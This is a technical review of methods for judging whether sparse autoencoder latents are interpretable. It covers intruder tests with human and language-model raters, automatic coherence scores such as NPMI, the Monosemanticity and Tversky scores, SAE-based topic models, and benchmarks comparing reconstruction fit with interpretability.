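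| Prompts per latent | Standard error at 65% accuracy | Lowest score that beats guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 points | 75% (3 of 4) |
| 10 | 15 points | 50% (5 of 10) |
| 20 | 11 points | 40% (8 of 20) |
| 50 | 7 points | 32% (16 of 50) |
| 100 | 5 points | 28% (28 of 100) |

Paulo and Belrose sorted latents into bands of 20 points, from below 20 per cent (not interpretable) to above 80 (very highly interpretable). With ten prompts, scores between 20 and 40 per cent are indistinguishable from guessing. A rater who can only guess still has about a one-in-three chance of scoring 30 per cent or more on a latent, so more latents may be unreadable than the one in seven that scored below 30.

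The differences between latents are nevertheless real. If every latent had a true accuracy of 65 per cent and were tested on ten prompts, about 9 per cent of them would score above 80 per cent and fewer than 1 per cent would score below 30 per cent. The observed shares were about 33 and 14 per cent. The overall average is also fairly precise, with a standard error of roughly four points for 56 latents, so the study measures these dictionaries as a whole much more precisely than any one latent.

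The two human raters' scores on 40 latents, with three to five prompts each, had a correlation of 0.87. If the raters had answered different items, chance should have lowered the correlation to about 0.6 with so few prompts, so they presumably answered the same ones. In that case, the correlation shows that two people who built the test agree about particular sets of passages. Claude's correlations with them were 0.86 and 0.69. Neither result shows how outsiders would do, since raters who know how the test produces highlights and intruders may notice things that a paid worker would not.

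Language models can answer many more prompts, and 50 to 100 per latent reduce the error to a tolerable size. But more prompts don't correct a systematic difference between the model and people, or help if the items are too easy.

### Intruders from another decile

Accuracy fell as activations weakened, by up to 20 points between the highest decile and the lowest. It stayed well above chance even in the lowest decile, and for latents in the top band it stayed above 75 per cent in every decile. Weak activations of a good latent are therefore often recognisable. But this alone doesn't show whether they have the same meaning as the strong ones, since each item compares passages of one activation strength with a passage in which the latent is inactive.

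To find out, Paulo and Belrose changed the intruder. All five passages now activated the latent, four of them from one decile and the fifth from another. They set out what two simple kinds of latent would produce:

- If a latent stands for a single property that is either present or absent, the deciles should look alike, and accuracy should be about 20 per cent for every pair.
- If a latent stands for a single property that comes in degrees, such as how angry a text is, neighbouring deciles should be hard to tell apart and distant ones easier. It shouldn't matter which of the two supplies the intruder.

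Llama 3.1 70B was tested on 3,700 latents. It identified the intruder 51 per cent of the time when the other four passages came from the highest activation decile and the intruder came from the lowest. Accuracy fell to about 13 per cent, which is below chance, with four weakly activating passages and a strongly activating intruder. It almost never exceeded chance when the four passages came from a low decile.

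The 51 per cent figure rules out most latents standing for a single all-or-nothing property. The asymmetry counts against their standing for a simple scale, because one high value among four low ones should then be as easy to spot as the reverse.

A likely explanation is that the strong passages resemble each other while the weak ones vary more. Suppose a latent for units of measurement is strongly active on "2000 kg" and weakly active on "page 12", "several boxes", "a long way" and "half of them". Any of these weak passages looks out of place among four strong ones. But "2000 kg" is the clearest case of whatever the four weak passages have in common, so an evaluator looking for the odd one out will tend to pick one of the weak passages instead. Accuracy would then fall below 20 per cent, as it did. This explanation would also fit the Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues studied, whose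 weakest activations were mostly on non-Arabic text.

The experiment can't distinguish weak activations that express a fainter version of the meaning from weak activations that are partly noise. It averages over thousands of latents, so it could hide a minority whose activation strength does track the degree of the meaning. No humans took this version of the test. Llama's scores on the ordinary test correlated well with human scores (0.76), but telling degrees of a property apart is a different skill.

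### Easy intruders

A random intruder is easy to spot. Bricken and colleagues found many latents for "the" in different contexts. If a rater saw four passages with "the" highlighted and a fifth with "walked" highlighted, the rater would spot the intruder immediately. The rater would score 100 per cent on every one of those latents without learning how they differ. The same would happen with the invented latent for polite rejections, because a random passage is unlikely to contain a "but" from some other kind of text.

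An intruder tests whether a rater has understood the context only if it contains the same token in the wrong context. Such items are harder to construct and can be ambiguous. Klindt and colleagues give the example of "apple", "orange" and "android", where the intruder is "android" if the list is about fruit and "orange" if it is about operating systems. Four genuine passages usually make clear which property counts. But if all four have "the" highlighted and all four come from contracts, the rater has to guess which of the two properties the intruder lacks.

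Paulo and Belrose didn't report how well a simple rule that looked only at the highlighted tokens would do, so nobody knows how much of the 65 per cent reflects anything beyond those tokens. The answer may also differ between models, since SmolLM2 is tiny by current standards and a larger network may have more latents that depend on context. The conference version adds SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and a related kind of dictionary on Pythia-160M, but only language models rated those latents, so the human comparison still covers only SmolLM2. Intruder scores for the added latents correlated with fuzzing scores at 0.83 and 0.70, so the automatic scores agree with each other on other networks too.

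### The test on a protein model

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) was the first detailed check of these weaknesses. It applied the test to a network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, which take the place of tokens here. Each item had five windows of 33 residues. The evaluator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also received the protein's name and notes from a curated database.

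They scored 141 latents on 24 to 54 items each, 5,640 in all. Average accuracy was 0.34. Only 17 latents (12 per cent) reached 0.5, the threshold Jedryszek and Crook had set for calling a latent interpretable, but 61 (43 per cent) met the weaker criterion of scoring significantly better than guessing. Both criteria are defensible, so a claim that some share of a dictionary is interpretable means little unless it states the criterion. A fixed threshold also passes some latents and fails others when the difference between their scores is within sampling error. For a latent with the median 42 items, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.08. One latent failed with a score of 0.42, although database records confirmed that it tends to fire where a protein binds zinc.

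The share also depends on which latents a researcher samples. In an earlier design, Jedryszek and Crook compared latents that reappear when training starts from different random numbers with latents that don't. They found no difference, because matching the two groups on activation frequency left them with latents that fire often, and almost none of these had a clear pattern. They then drew the 141 latents from the 20th to 60th percentiles of frequency, where 9 of the 17 reproducible latents passed, compared with 8 of the other 124. They chose this band knowing that reproducibility was likely to matter there, so neither this contrast nor the 12 per cent describes the dictionary as a whole.

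Claude mostly detected the identity of the highlighted residues. A rule that compared only which amino acids were highlighted found 36 per cent of the intruders, slightly more than Claude did. Of the 17 latents that passed the test with Claude, 16 also passed with this rule. In the 150 items where the intruder had the same most common highlighted residue as the genuine windows, Claude's accuracy was 15 per cent, no better than guessing.

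This is the protein version of the problem with "the", so the same kind of rule may be worth running on text. The result may not fully carry over, because the prompt told Claude to consider amino-acid identity first, and a language model can presumably judge context better in an English sentence than in a stretch of protein. No person rated the protein latents. Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders that match the genuine windows in residue identity.

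Jedryszek and Crook also measured how well the highlights alone reveal the intruder. Their genuine windows are centred on the point where the latent is most active, so the central residue is always highlighted. If the intruder's highlights are placed at random, its central residue usually isn't highlighted. A rule using only the positions of the highlights, not the residues themselves, picked the intruder 80 per cent of the time. They removed this cue by copying the intruder's highlights from another genuine window of the same latent, which reduced the rule's accuracy to 20.4 per cent, practically chance. The number of highlights remained a smaller cue, adding about three percentage points to Claude's accuracy.

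Paulo and Belrose placed the intruder's highlights at random. The 80 per cent figure doesn't transfer directly, since it depends on how the passages line up with the activations. But many of their latents fire on several adjacent tokens, and scattered highlights would stand out among unbroken runs. However, one in seven latents scored below 30 per cent, and Llama 3.1 8B barely beat guessing. If the evaluators had noticed this cue, it should have helped with those latents too, since it was present in every item. It could still have raised the scores of some latents, and copying real highlight patterns onto the intruder would be an easy precaution.

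### Controls and missed activations

Even without a written explanation, the procedure involves some arbitrary choices. Jedryszek and Crook at first allowed Claude only 16 tokens for its answer, and it scored 17 per cent on 20 latents already known to track single amino acids, which should have been the easiest. With 512 tokens, it scored 97 per cent on the same latents. Without these known cases, they could not have told a faulty set-up from an unreadable dictionary. A control with five windows from unrelated latents stayed at 17 per cent, as expected. Claude was also more accurate when the intruder came last in the list (40 per cent) than when it came first (28 per cent). Random ordering keeps this bias from favouring particular latents, but it adds noise.

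Testing all 2,048 latents in the dictionary would cost roughly $420, or about 20 cents per latent. At that rate, testing a million latents would cost about $200,000.

An intruder test also can't show how much a latent misses. Klindt and colleagues distinguish specificity, which word intrusion measures, from sensitivity, which they suggest measuring with an adapted form of topic intrusion. A latent is specific if the things that activate it belong together, and sensitive if it is active on most things of that kind. Among the protein latents that passed, one fires strongly on 98 per cent of all tryptophans and another on 0.3 per cent of all histidines. The histidine latent is concentrated on a short motif found in many enzymes, where it catches 9 of the 23 examples in the data. The other 14 never appear as genuine windows in an intruder item, because the test draws genuine windows only from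 places where the latent is active.

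## Automatic coherence scores for dictionary latents

Topic modellers had used NPMI to avoid the cost of intrusion tests, but NPMI scores a list of different words, and many latents have no such list.

### Why NPMI does not transfer directly

Suppose a latent is active on "the" in legal contracts. The ten tokens that activate it most strongly are all "the", and since a word's NPMI with itself is 1, the list gets a perfect score. Each of the hundred or so latents for "the" that Bricken and colleagues found in one dictionary would get the same score, as would a latent that fired on "the" at random. Removing the repeats leaves a single word and no pairs to score.

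NPMI can also be too low for a coherent latent. The top words of the invented latent for polite rejections are "but", "unfortunately", "although" and "however". Writers tend to use only one of these words at a time, so the words may occur together little more often than chance predicts. The formula also doesn't include the context in which a latent fires, so a latent that was active on these four words in any kind of text would get the same score.

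*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) scores a different list, made up of the tokens that a latent most strongly pushes the language model to predict. One of its metrics is the average cosine similarity between the tokens' embeddings. Another compares spelling, using the number of single-letter edits that turn one token into the other:

$$1 - \frac{\text{edits}}{\text{length of the longer token}}$$

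The words "run" and "running" score 1 − 4/7 = 0.43, but "cat" and "car" score 0.67, so the metric detects similar spelling better than shared meaning. A third metric is the share of strings that are still distinct after lowercasing and removing punctuation, which exposes a list of one word in several forms. All three metrics describe a latent's effect on the output, but they don't show whether the passages that activate it have anything in common.

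### Example embedding scoring

Paulo and Belrose proposed a cheap score that compares whole passages. It uses a sentence embedding model, which turns a passage into a single vector so that passages with similar content get similar vectors. For each latent, they take a set $E^+$ of passages from one activation decile and a set $E^-$ of random passages that don't activate the latent. In slightly simplified notation, the score of a further passage $q$ is

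$$s(q) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{e\in E^+}\cos(q,e) - \sum_{e\in E^-}\cos(q,e)\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of passages in each set. If the activating passages resemble each other, a new activating passage should have a higher $s$ than a new non-activating one. The latent's final score is the AUROC, the probability that this happens for a randomly chosen pair. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

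The embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has only 22 million parameters, so the method is very fast. But its scores correlated at 0.48 with human accuracy in intruder detection, compared with 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. The method was also poor at telling activation deciles apart. The AUROC was close to 0.5 even for distant deciles, except when one of them was the highest, where it reached 0.64 to 0.70.

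Paulo and Belrose suspect that the embedding depends too much on the passage as a whole and too little on the token where the latent is active. They highlight that token, but an off-the-shelf embedding model is unlikely to use the highlighting correctly. This would bias the score towards latents for subject matter. A latent that fires on every semicolon is easy for a person to recognise, but its passages can be about anything, so its AUROC would be near 0.5, while a latent for chemistry would score much higher. A change in training that produced more latents for subject matter and fewer for punctuation could therefore raise the average score without making the dictionary easier to understand.

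### The Monosemanticity Score

Highlighting isn't needed when a latent has only one activation per input, as in SAEs trained on vectors that each represent a whole image. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained such SAEs on CLIP, a network that represents images and captions in the same vector space.

Their Monosemanticity Score measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other. An outside image encoder, DINOv2, turns each image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between images $n$ and $m$. The latent's activation on image $n$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is $\tilde a_n$. The score is a weighted average over all pairs of different images:

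$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

Suppose a latent has activations of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 on three images and 0 on the rest. The first image has a similarity of 0.8 to the second and 0.2 to the third, and the second and third have a similarity of 0.1. The weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, so the score is (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.025)/1.25 = 0.42.

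(The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. A latent active on 1 per cent of the images could then never score above 0.0001. Since the paper reports scores of 0.9 and higher, Pach and colleagues presumably computed the weighted average shown here.)

To test the score, 71 Mechanical Turk workers answered 1,000 questions. Each question showed the most strongly activating images of two neurons or latents and asked which set was more focused on one thing. Three workers answered each question, and their majority answer was compared with the score. The two agreed 93.5 per cent of the time when the neurons' or latents' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7 per cent of the time when they differed by less than 0.1, where guessing would give 50. The overall figure of 79 per cent assumes that all differences up to 0.9 are equally common,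 but two versions of the same dictionary are likely to differ by much less. The workers also saw only strongly activating images, so the study doesn't test what the score measures about weaker activations.

Pach and colleagues mainly reported the score of the highest-scoring unit in each model. CLIP's best neuron scored 0.01. The best latent in one type of SAE scored between 0.57 and 0.73 when the dictionary was as wide as the original layer, and 1.00 when it was 64 times as wide. The gap between neurons and latents is far too large to dismiss, but the comparison between widths is less informative because a wider dictionary has more latents to pick the best from. A latent that was active on only two nearly identical photographs would also score close to 1.

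### The Tversky score

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, showed that the Monosemanticity Score depends heavily on the encoder used to measure image similarity. Some encoders place all images in a narrow part of the vector space, so even unrelated images appear similar. The average cosine similarity between images was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. Monosemanticity Scores followed the same order, highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3. A dictionary can therefore get a better score just because the researcher chose a different encoder.

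Their alternative needs no outside network. It describes each image by the set $B_n$ of latents that are active on it, counting a latent as active if it exceeds its average activation in the training data. Two images are similar if they activate many of the same latents. The measure comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who in 1977 described similarity in terms of shared and distinctive features:

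$$T(B_i,B_j) = \frac{|B_i\cap B_j|}{|B_i\cap B_j| + \alpha\,|B_i\setminus B_j| + \beta\,|B_j\setminus B_i|}$$

Filus and Pokuciński set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1, which makes $T$ the number of shared latents divided by the number active on either image. If one photograph activates latents for wings, beaks, feathers and sky, and another activates those for wings, beaks, feathers and branches, $T$ is 3/5 = 0.6. A latent's score is the average of $T$ over up to 1,000 pairs of images on which it is active.

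A latent with one meaning should usually fire alongside similar sets of other latents, as a latent for wings does with one for beaks. But a latent for the colour red would score low despite its obvious meaning, because it would fire on apples, buses and flags, which share few other latents.

The score also depends on how many latents the SAE allows to be active. Two images that share only the latent under test score 1/19, or about 0.05, if each activates ten latents, but 1/127, or about 0.008, if each activates 64. Filus and Pokuciński found that TopK SAEs with ten active latents scored much higher than those with more, but the difference may be partly due to this arithmetic.

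They compared the score with the Monosemanticity Score but didn't test it on people. The correlation between the two scores across latents ranged from 0.22 to 0.93, depending on the SAE. They also trained a classifier to recognise 100 kinds of object from the latents, then switched off the latents that mattered most for each kind. The classifier tended to lose more accuracy with SAEs that had higher average scores, which suggests that these SAEs concentrate the information about an object in fewer latents. With four latents switched off, the correlations were as follows:

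| Network under study | Tversky score and loss of accuracy | Monosemanticity Score and loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Each correlation covers 18 SAEs that differ in width, type and number of active latents. Allowing fewer active latents often raised both the score and the loss of accuracy, so the correlations don't show that the score predicts anything among SAEs with the same settings.

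### Using the scores to judge new training methods

Researchers already use the Monosemanticity Score to choose between training methods. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) added two sparsity penalties to TopK SAEs trained on image embeddings. One discourages activity in latents that just miss selection, and the other concentrates activation in fewer latents. They chose the strength of each penalty that raised the Monosemanticity Score most on validation images without harming reconstruction, then reported the same score on test images as their main result. Using new images guards against settings that scored well on the validation images by chance, but any bias in the score affects both the tuning and the final result.

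The first penalty raised the average score in all 18 comparisons. The gains were between 0.008 and 0.041 with CLIP and SigLIP2 embeddings, and between 0.038 and 0.128 with embeddings from a network trained to classify images. All but two of the gains were below 0.1. When two scores differed by less than that in Pach and colleagues' user study, workers agreed with the score little more often than chance. Each average covers thousands of latents, so a small difference can be statistically reliable even if nobody could see it in a single pair. But the user study provides little evidence that people would find the new dictionaries clearer.

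Jacquier and colleagues also used a second measure that needs no encoder. For each latent, they found the most common label among the images that activated it and calculated that label's share. The average share rose from 0.22 to 0.28 on CLIP embeddings with 32 active latents, and from 0.24 to 0.38 on the classification network's embeddings. This supports the claim that the latents became more selective, at least for labeled kinds of object. A latent for stripes would still get a low share because it fires on both zebras and shirts.

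They also inspected example images themselves but reported no test with outside raters. The human evidence for the score therefore comes from other dictionaries. Similarly, when researchers began ranking neural topic models by NPMI, the human evidence for NPMI came from older topic models. Mimno and colleagues took more care in 2011, when they trained a topic model for coherence and had experts judge its topics.

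### Topics made of latents

Two recent methods use SAEs to build topic models, which makes the older tests directly applicable. Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, replaced the words in a topic model with latents. Their group includes David Blei, who had co-authored both LDA and the 2009 intrusion experiments. To construct a Mechanistic Topic Model, they

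1. run each document through the language model Gemma 2 9B and an SAE with about 16,000 latents,
2. count the tokens on which each latent is strongly active, meaning above the 80th percentile of its non-zero activations,
3. remove latents for grammar, formatting, programming and mathematics, along with very common ones, and
4. fit a topic model to these counts as if they were word counts.

The third step removes nearly half of the latents, and the models did poorly without it. A topic is then a list of weighted latents, each represented by a short written description from a public database. One topic found in Reddit comments includes "expressions of disbelief or surprise" and "words expressing strangeness or oddity".

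NPMI works again here because the latents in a topic are distinct items that can occur in the same document. Zheng and colleagues chose each model's settings using NPMI multiplied by topic diversity. To compare word topics with latent topics, they used GPT-4.1 instead, because the two vocabularies have different frequencies. GPT-4.1 rated each topic from 1 to 3 and tried to find an intruder among five of its words or descriptions. They also computed diversity from the top 25 items of every topic. Each cell of the table gives the rating, the share of intruders found and the diversity. The prefix "m" marks the versions built on latents.

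| | Wikipedia | Reddit comments | Poems | Short stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 2.83 / 0.77 / 0.63 | 2.20 / 0.56 / 0.54 | 2.30 / 0.55 / 0.47 | 2.63 / 0.79 / 0.58 |
| mLDA | 2.77 / 0.85 / 0.68 | 2.77 / 0.80 / 0.83 | 2.61 / 0.73 / 0.64 | 2.78 / 0.80 / 0.58 |
| BERTopic | 2.97 / 0.86 / 0.65 | 2.76 / 0.80 / 0.78 | 2.36 / 0.51 / 0.63 | 2.53 / 0.65 / 0.60 |
| mBERTopic | 2.76 / 0.85 / 0.60 | 2.80 / 0.88 / 0.85 | 2.28 / 0.53 / 0.38 | 2.61 / 0.71 / 0.36 |

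Latents helped LDA most on short comments and poems, where the same theme may appear in very different words. Choosing a model by coherence alone can favor one with more repetitive topics. On short stories, mBERTopic beat BERTopic on both coherence measures, but its topics were more repetitive, with a diversity of only 0.36.

The coherence scores are probably too high for all the models. Before the evaluation, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove up to two items per topic that didn't seem to belong, and then used GPT-4.1 again to judge the rest. A word like "taxis" in the topic about legislation might have been removed before the test. They treated every model the same way, so comparisons between models are fairer than the absolute scores. The tests also judge the latents' descriptions, not their activations, so a topic can look coherent because several wrong descriptions happen to agree.

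### Latents as topics

Girrbach and Akata treat each latent as a small topic in its own right. Their SAE takes one embedding vector per document, and they derive its training loss from an imaginary account of how that vector comes about:

1. Draw the document's topic proportions $\theta$, as in LDA.
2. Draw many small contributions. Each belongs to one topic, chosen according to $\theta$, and adds a random amount of that topic's direction.
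3. Add up the contributions and some Gaussian noise to get the embedding $D$.

If the contributions are numerous and small, $D$ is approximately $W\mathbf{a}$ plus noise. The columns of $W$ are the topic directions, and $\mathbf{a} = s\theta$, where $s$ is the total strength of the contributions. Finding the most probable $\mathbf{a}$ for a given document then means minimising

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|D - W\mathbf{a}\|_2^2 + \beta\|\mathbf{a}\|_1, \qquad \mathbf{a}\ge 0$$

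which is the classic SAE loss. The squared error comes from the Gaussian noise. The L1 penalty comes from assuming that $s$ follows an exponential distribution, whose negative log probability is $\beta s$ plus a constant. Since the entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are non-negative and add up to $s$, their L1 norm is also $s$.

The assumptions are not fully consistent. In general, $s$ follows a Gamma distribution with shape parameter $\kappa$. Replacing the random sums of contributions with $\theta$ is accurate when $\kappa$ is large, but the L1 loss appears only when $\kappa = 1$. The derivation shows that SAEs and topic models are closely related under special conditions, but it doesn't show that every SAE is exactly a topic model.

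Girrbach and Akata learn a distribution over words for each latent to get topics that people can read. They predict each document's words from its active latents and a background distribution, which accounts for words that are common across documents. They then group latents with similar words, reducing 3,072 latents to between 50 and 500 topics.

Microsoft's language model Phi-4 rated each topic's top 20 words from 0 to 100 and tried to pick out an intruder mixed in with five of them. Across five text collections, it found 54 per cent of the intruders in the SAE topics when there were 50 topics and 40 per cent when there were 500. The figures for the best of eight neural topic models were 45 and 32 per cent, and random guessing would find 17 per cent. The SAE topics' average rating was 77 with 50 topics and 71 with 500.

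These figures can't be compared with those from other studies. Phi-4 found 21 per cent of the intruders in 50 topics from D-VAE, while GPT-4.1 found 91 per cent in Zheng and colleagues' D-VAE topics from Wikipedia. The two studies used different document collections, settings, numbers of top words and evaluators. Girrbach and Akata ran no human test and relied on earlier evidence that language models agree with people. That evidence was stronger for ratings than for intrusion.

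### Matching topics to documents

Girrbach and Akata also tested whether topics fit the documents the model assigns them to. For each document, they picked one active and one inactive topic and asked Phi-4 whether each was relevant. This adapts the 2009 topic intrusion task, but the evaluator judges each topic separately and can reject both.

Phi-4's answers matched the model's assignments 66.5 per cent of the time. It accepted only 38.3 per cent of the active topics, so it must have rejected about 95 per cent of the inactive ones. Rejecting every topic would have scored 50 per cent overall. The best rival, AVITM, scored 61.7 per cent overall and 29.0 per cent on active topics.

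The assignments may be right even if the acceptance rate is low. The sampled topic only had to be active, perhaps weakly, whereas the raters in 2009 saw the three topics with the largest shares. Broad topics may also seem irrelevant to a particular document. The success on inactive topics is weak evidence too, because a randomly chosen inactive topic usually has nothing to do with the document. To find out whether a latent misses things it should respond to, an experimenter would have to pick inactive latents closely related to the text.

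Zheng and colleagues developed another document-level test, topic judge. GPT-4.1 reads a document and the main topics that two models assign to it, then chooses the set that describes the document better. A statistical model converts the wins and losses into a ranking. Mechanistic Topic Models beat their word-based counterparts in 42 of 48 comparisons. Zheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to consider emotion and style as well as subject matter, which suits latents better than keyword lists.

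They checked this test with 68 people on Wikipedia articles and poems. The rank correlation between human and GPT-4.1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. Each correlation covers only eight models, so it is weak evidence about small differences. But people judged the same models that the automatic test ranked, a check that Jacquier and colleagues' study lacked.

### Near-duplicate latents

Coherence scores judge one latent at a time, so they miss repetition, just as they do in topic models. In Girrbach and Akata's results for Twitter, the neural topic model FASTopic produced 50 topics with practically identical top words. These topics had an average rating of 61 out of 100, slightly higher than AVITM's varied topics. Intrusion accuracy for FASTopic was 14 per cent, no better than guessing, because the intruder came from another topic with the same words.

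Intruder detection for latents lacks even this safeguard, because a passage that doesn't activate a latent doesn't activate an exact copy of it either. If one latent is easy to recognise, a thousand copies will all get the same high score. Duplication can also raise the Tversky score. If two images each activate ten latents and share only one, their score is 1/19 ≈ 0.05. If the shared latent exists in five copies and each image still has ten active latents, their score is 5/15 ≈ 0.33.

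A diversity measure is therefore necessary. The usual one is the share of distinct words among all top words, but its maximum can fall as topics are added. With 500 topics, 20 top words per topic and a vocabulary of 5,000, it can't exceed one half. Girrbach and Akata instead used word mover's distance, the smallest total distance that one topic's words must move in a word vector space to match another's. This measure counts "doctor" and "physician" as close, and its values remain comparable when the number of topics changes. For the latents of a language model, however, any comparison of top words would treat all the latents for "the" as duplicates, even though they fire in different contexts.

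Another option is to compare the latents' directions. Confusingly, dictionary learning researchers use "coherence" to mean the largest cosine similarity between any two dictionary entries, and *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports this value for SAEs. High coherence in this sense is a warning sign because at least two latents point in almost the same direction. Since the value is a maximum, it doesn't show how many such pairs there are.

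Latents with the same meaning can also have different directions. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) trained separate SAEs on the image and caption vectors of networks like CLIP. For each of 65 kinds of object, it found the latent in each SAE that best detected that object. The average cosine distance between the two latents' directions was 0.51, where 0 means identical and 1 means perpendicular. A single SAE trained on both kinds of vector may therefore learn one latent for pictures of jets and another for captions about jets. Comparing their directions or the inputs on which they fire could miss this pair, since one responds to images and the other to text. A person who saw the top examples of both would probably give them the same label.

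## Whether better reconstruction means more interpretable latents

Most researchers who propose a new kind of sparse autoencoder (SAE) show that it reconstructs activations better than earlier kinds, much as topic modellers once compared held-out likelihood. The 2009 experiments showed that a topic model with better likelihood could have less coherent topics. An SAE generally reconstructs better if it can use more latents at once, so a better fit normally means a lower reconstruction error at the same L0, the average number of latents active on a token.

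### SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models and applied eight measures to them. The SAEs had 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. The main measure of fit was loss recovered:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Each $H$ is the language model's average next-token loss. $H_{\text{orig}}$ is its normal loss, $H^*$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace them. If these are 2.5, 2.8 and 10, loss recovered is $(10 - 2.8)/(10 - 2.5) = 0.96$. Scores near 1 are therefore common, even when the reconstruction makes the model noticeably worse.

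GPT-4o mini judged interpretability by doing a version of the detection task with 14 passages for each latent. Ten of these were random, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would usually score about 71 per cent. No people rated these latents.

Reconstruction and interpretability both generally improved as SAE dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Reconstruction also improved as L0 rose, but interpretability was often better at low L0.

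The result for dictionary size differs from the 2009 result for topic models, where adding topics improved likelihood but often lowered model precision. This may be partly because adding topics also made the intruders harder to spot, whereas narrower latents don't make the random passages in SAEBench harder to reject.

Karvonen and colleagues' main evidence against judging SAEs by reconstruction alone came from the Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries, with broad concepts in the smallest and finer ones in the rest. At the usual values of L0, it reconstructed worse than two related designs: TopK, which limits the number of active latents on each token, and BatchTopK, which limits the number across a batch of tokens. But it did best on five of the eight measures.

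One of the five was feature absorption, a fault that the training objective encourages. Suppose an SAE has one latent for mammals and another for pigs. Both should be active on "pig", but the pig latent makes the mammal latent redundant there, so the SAE can use one fewer active latent by switching the mammal latent off for pigs. The mammal latent then represents "mammals except pigs", and an intruder test would probably not detect the gap.

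Two of the other four measures have since turned out to be unreliable. Both remove the latents most closely linked to a concept and check the effect on classifiers. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that both scores could fall as an SAE received more training. In Chanin's test on artificial data with a known correct dictionary, one of the two measures, spurious correlation removal, scored that dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The Matryoshka design still led on absorption and two more measures, but none of the five measures tests whether a person can understand a latent. The five measures show that fit is a poor guide to some other qualities of a dictionary.

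It is even harder to check whether small improvements in fit make latents more interpretable. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, with three training runs each. Reconstruction measures distinguished the variants, but the interpretability score did not do so reliably. The measures' rankings of the variants were also almost uncorrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.08.

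### Human ratings of three designs

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, in which a latent stays at zero until its input passes a learned threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, this design reconstructed activations better than the earlier Gated SAE at the same L0, and at least as well as TopK.

Five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs, which covered the three designs, several parts of the network and three levels of sparsity. For each latent, they saw examples from its whole range of activation and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether it mostly had a single meaning. The answers were similar for all three designs, so better reconstruction did not visibly improve or reduce interpretability.

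Each design received only 135 ratings, so the share of "yes" answers would have had to differ by about 12 percentage points to be statistically significant. The raters also judged latents picked at random, and the sample would usually miss the few that were active on over 10 per cent of tokens. These made up less than 0.06 per cent of a dictionary of 131,000, but JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more of them, and they tended to be less interpretable. If there were 70 of them, an average of at least seven would be active on each token. A dictionary can therefore have a high average rating even though a noticeable part of each reconstruction comes from latents that are hard to interpret.

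Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to the 2009 design, because it reports human judgments of several models alongside their fit. But it used ratings instead of intruders. Paulo and Belrose gave people intruder tests, but their human results cover only four SAEs, each from a different layer, with the same design and number of active latents. Those results can't show whether a better-fitting SAE of the same layer is easier to interpret.

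A full repeat would compare SAEs of the same layer, width and L0 that differ in reconstruction error. Judging by the standard error in Paulo and Belrose's study, scores for individual latents have a standard deviation of about 30 points. Detecting a five-point difference between two dictionaries 90% of the time would then take about 750 latents from each. With ten items per latent, that makes 15,000 answers, similar in scale to the word intrusion experiments of 2009.

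### Reconstruction beside a coherence score

The study of sparsity penalties by Jacquier and colleagues reports both reconstruction fit and the Monosemanticity Score. Each cell below gives results for ImageNet photographs, with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the image embeddings that the SAE reproduces, followed by the average Monosemanticity Score. The first penalty acts on latents that just miss selection, and the second penalty concentrates activation in fewer latents.

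| Embeddings and penalty | 32 active latents | 64 active latents | 128 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, none | 0.775 / 0.498 | 0.824 / 0.464 | 0.873 / 0.424 |
| CLIP, first penalty | 0.774 / 0.526 | 0.824 / 0.505 | 0.874 / 0.444 |
| CLIP, second penalty | 0.777 / 0.503 | 0.826 / 0.483 | 0.875 / 0.432 |
| Classification network, none | 0.776 / 0.346 | 0.808 / 0.239 | 0.839 / 0.155 |
| Classification network, first penalty | 0.780 / 0.474 | 0.810 / 0.309 | 0.839 / 0.193 |
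| Classification network, second penalty | 0.800 / 0.414 | 0.824 / 0.289 | 0.843 / 0.164 |

Allowing more active latents per image improves reconstruction but lowers the score, partly because each latent is then active on more images. The dictionaries have 8,192 latents, so the average latent is active on 0.4 per cent of images when 32 are allowed per image and on 1.6 per cent when 128 are. A latent that covers four times as many images will usually cover more varied ones.

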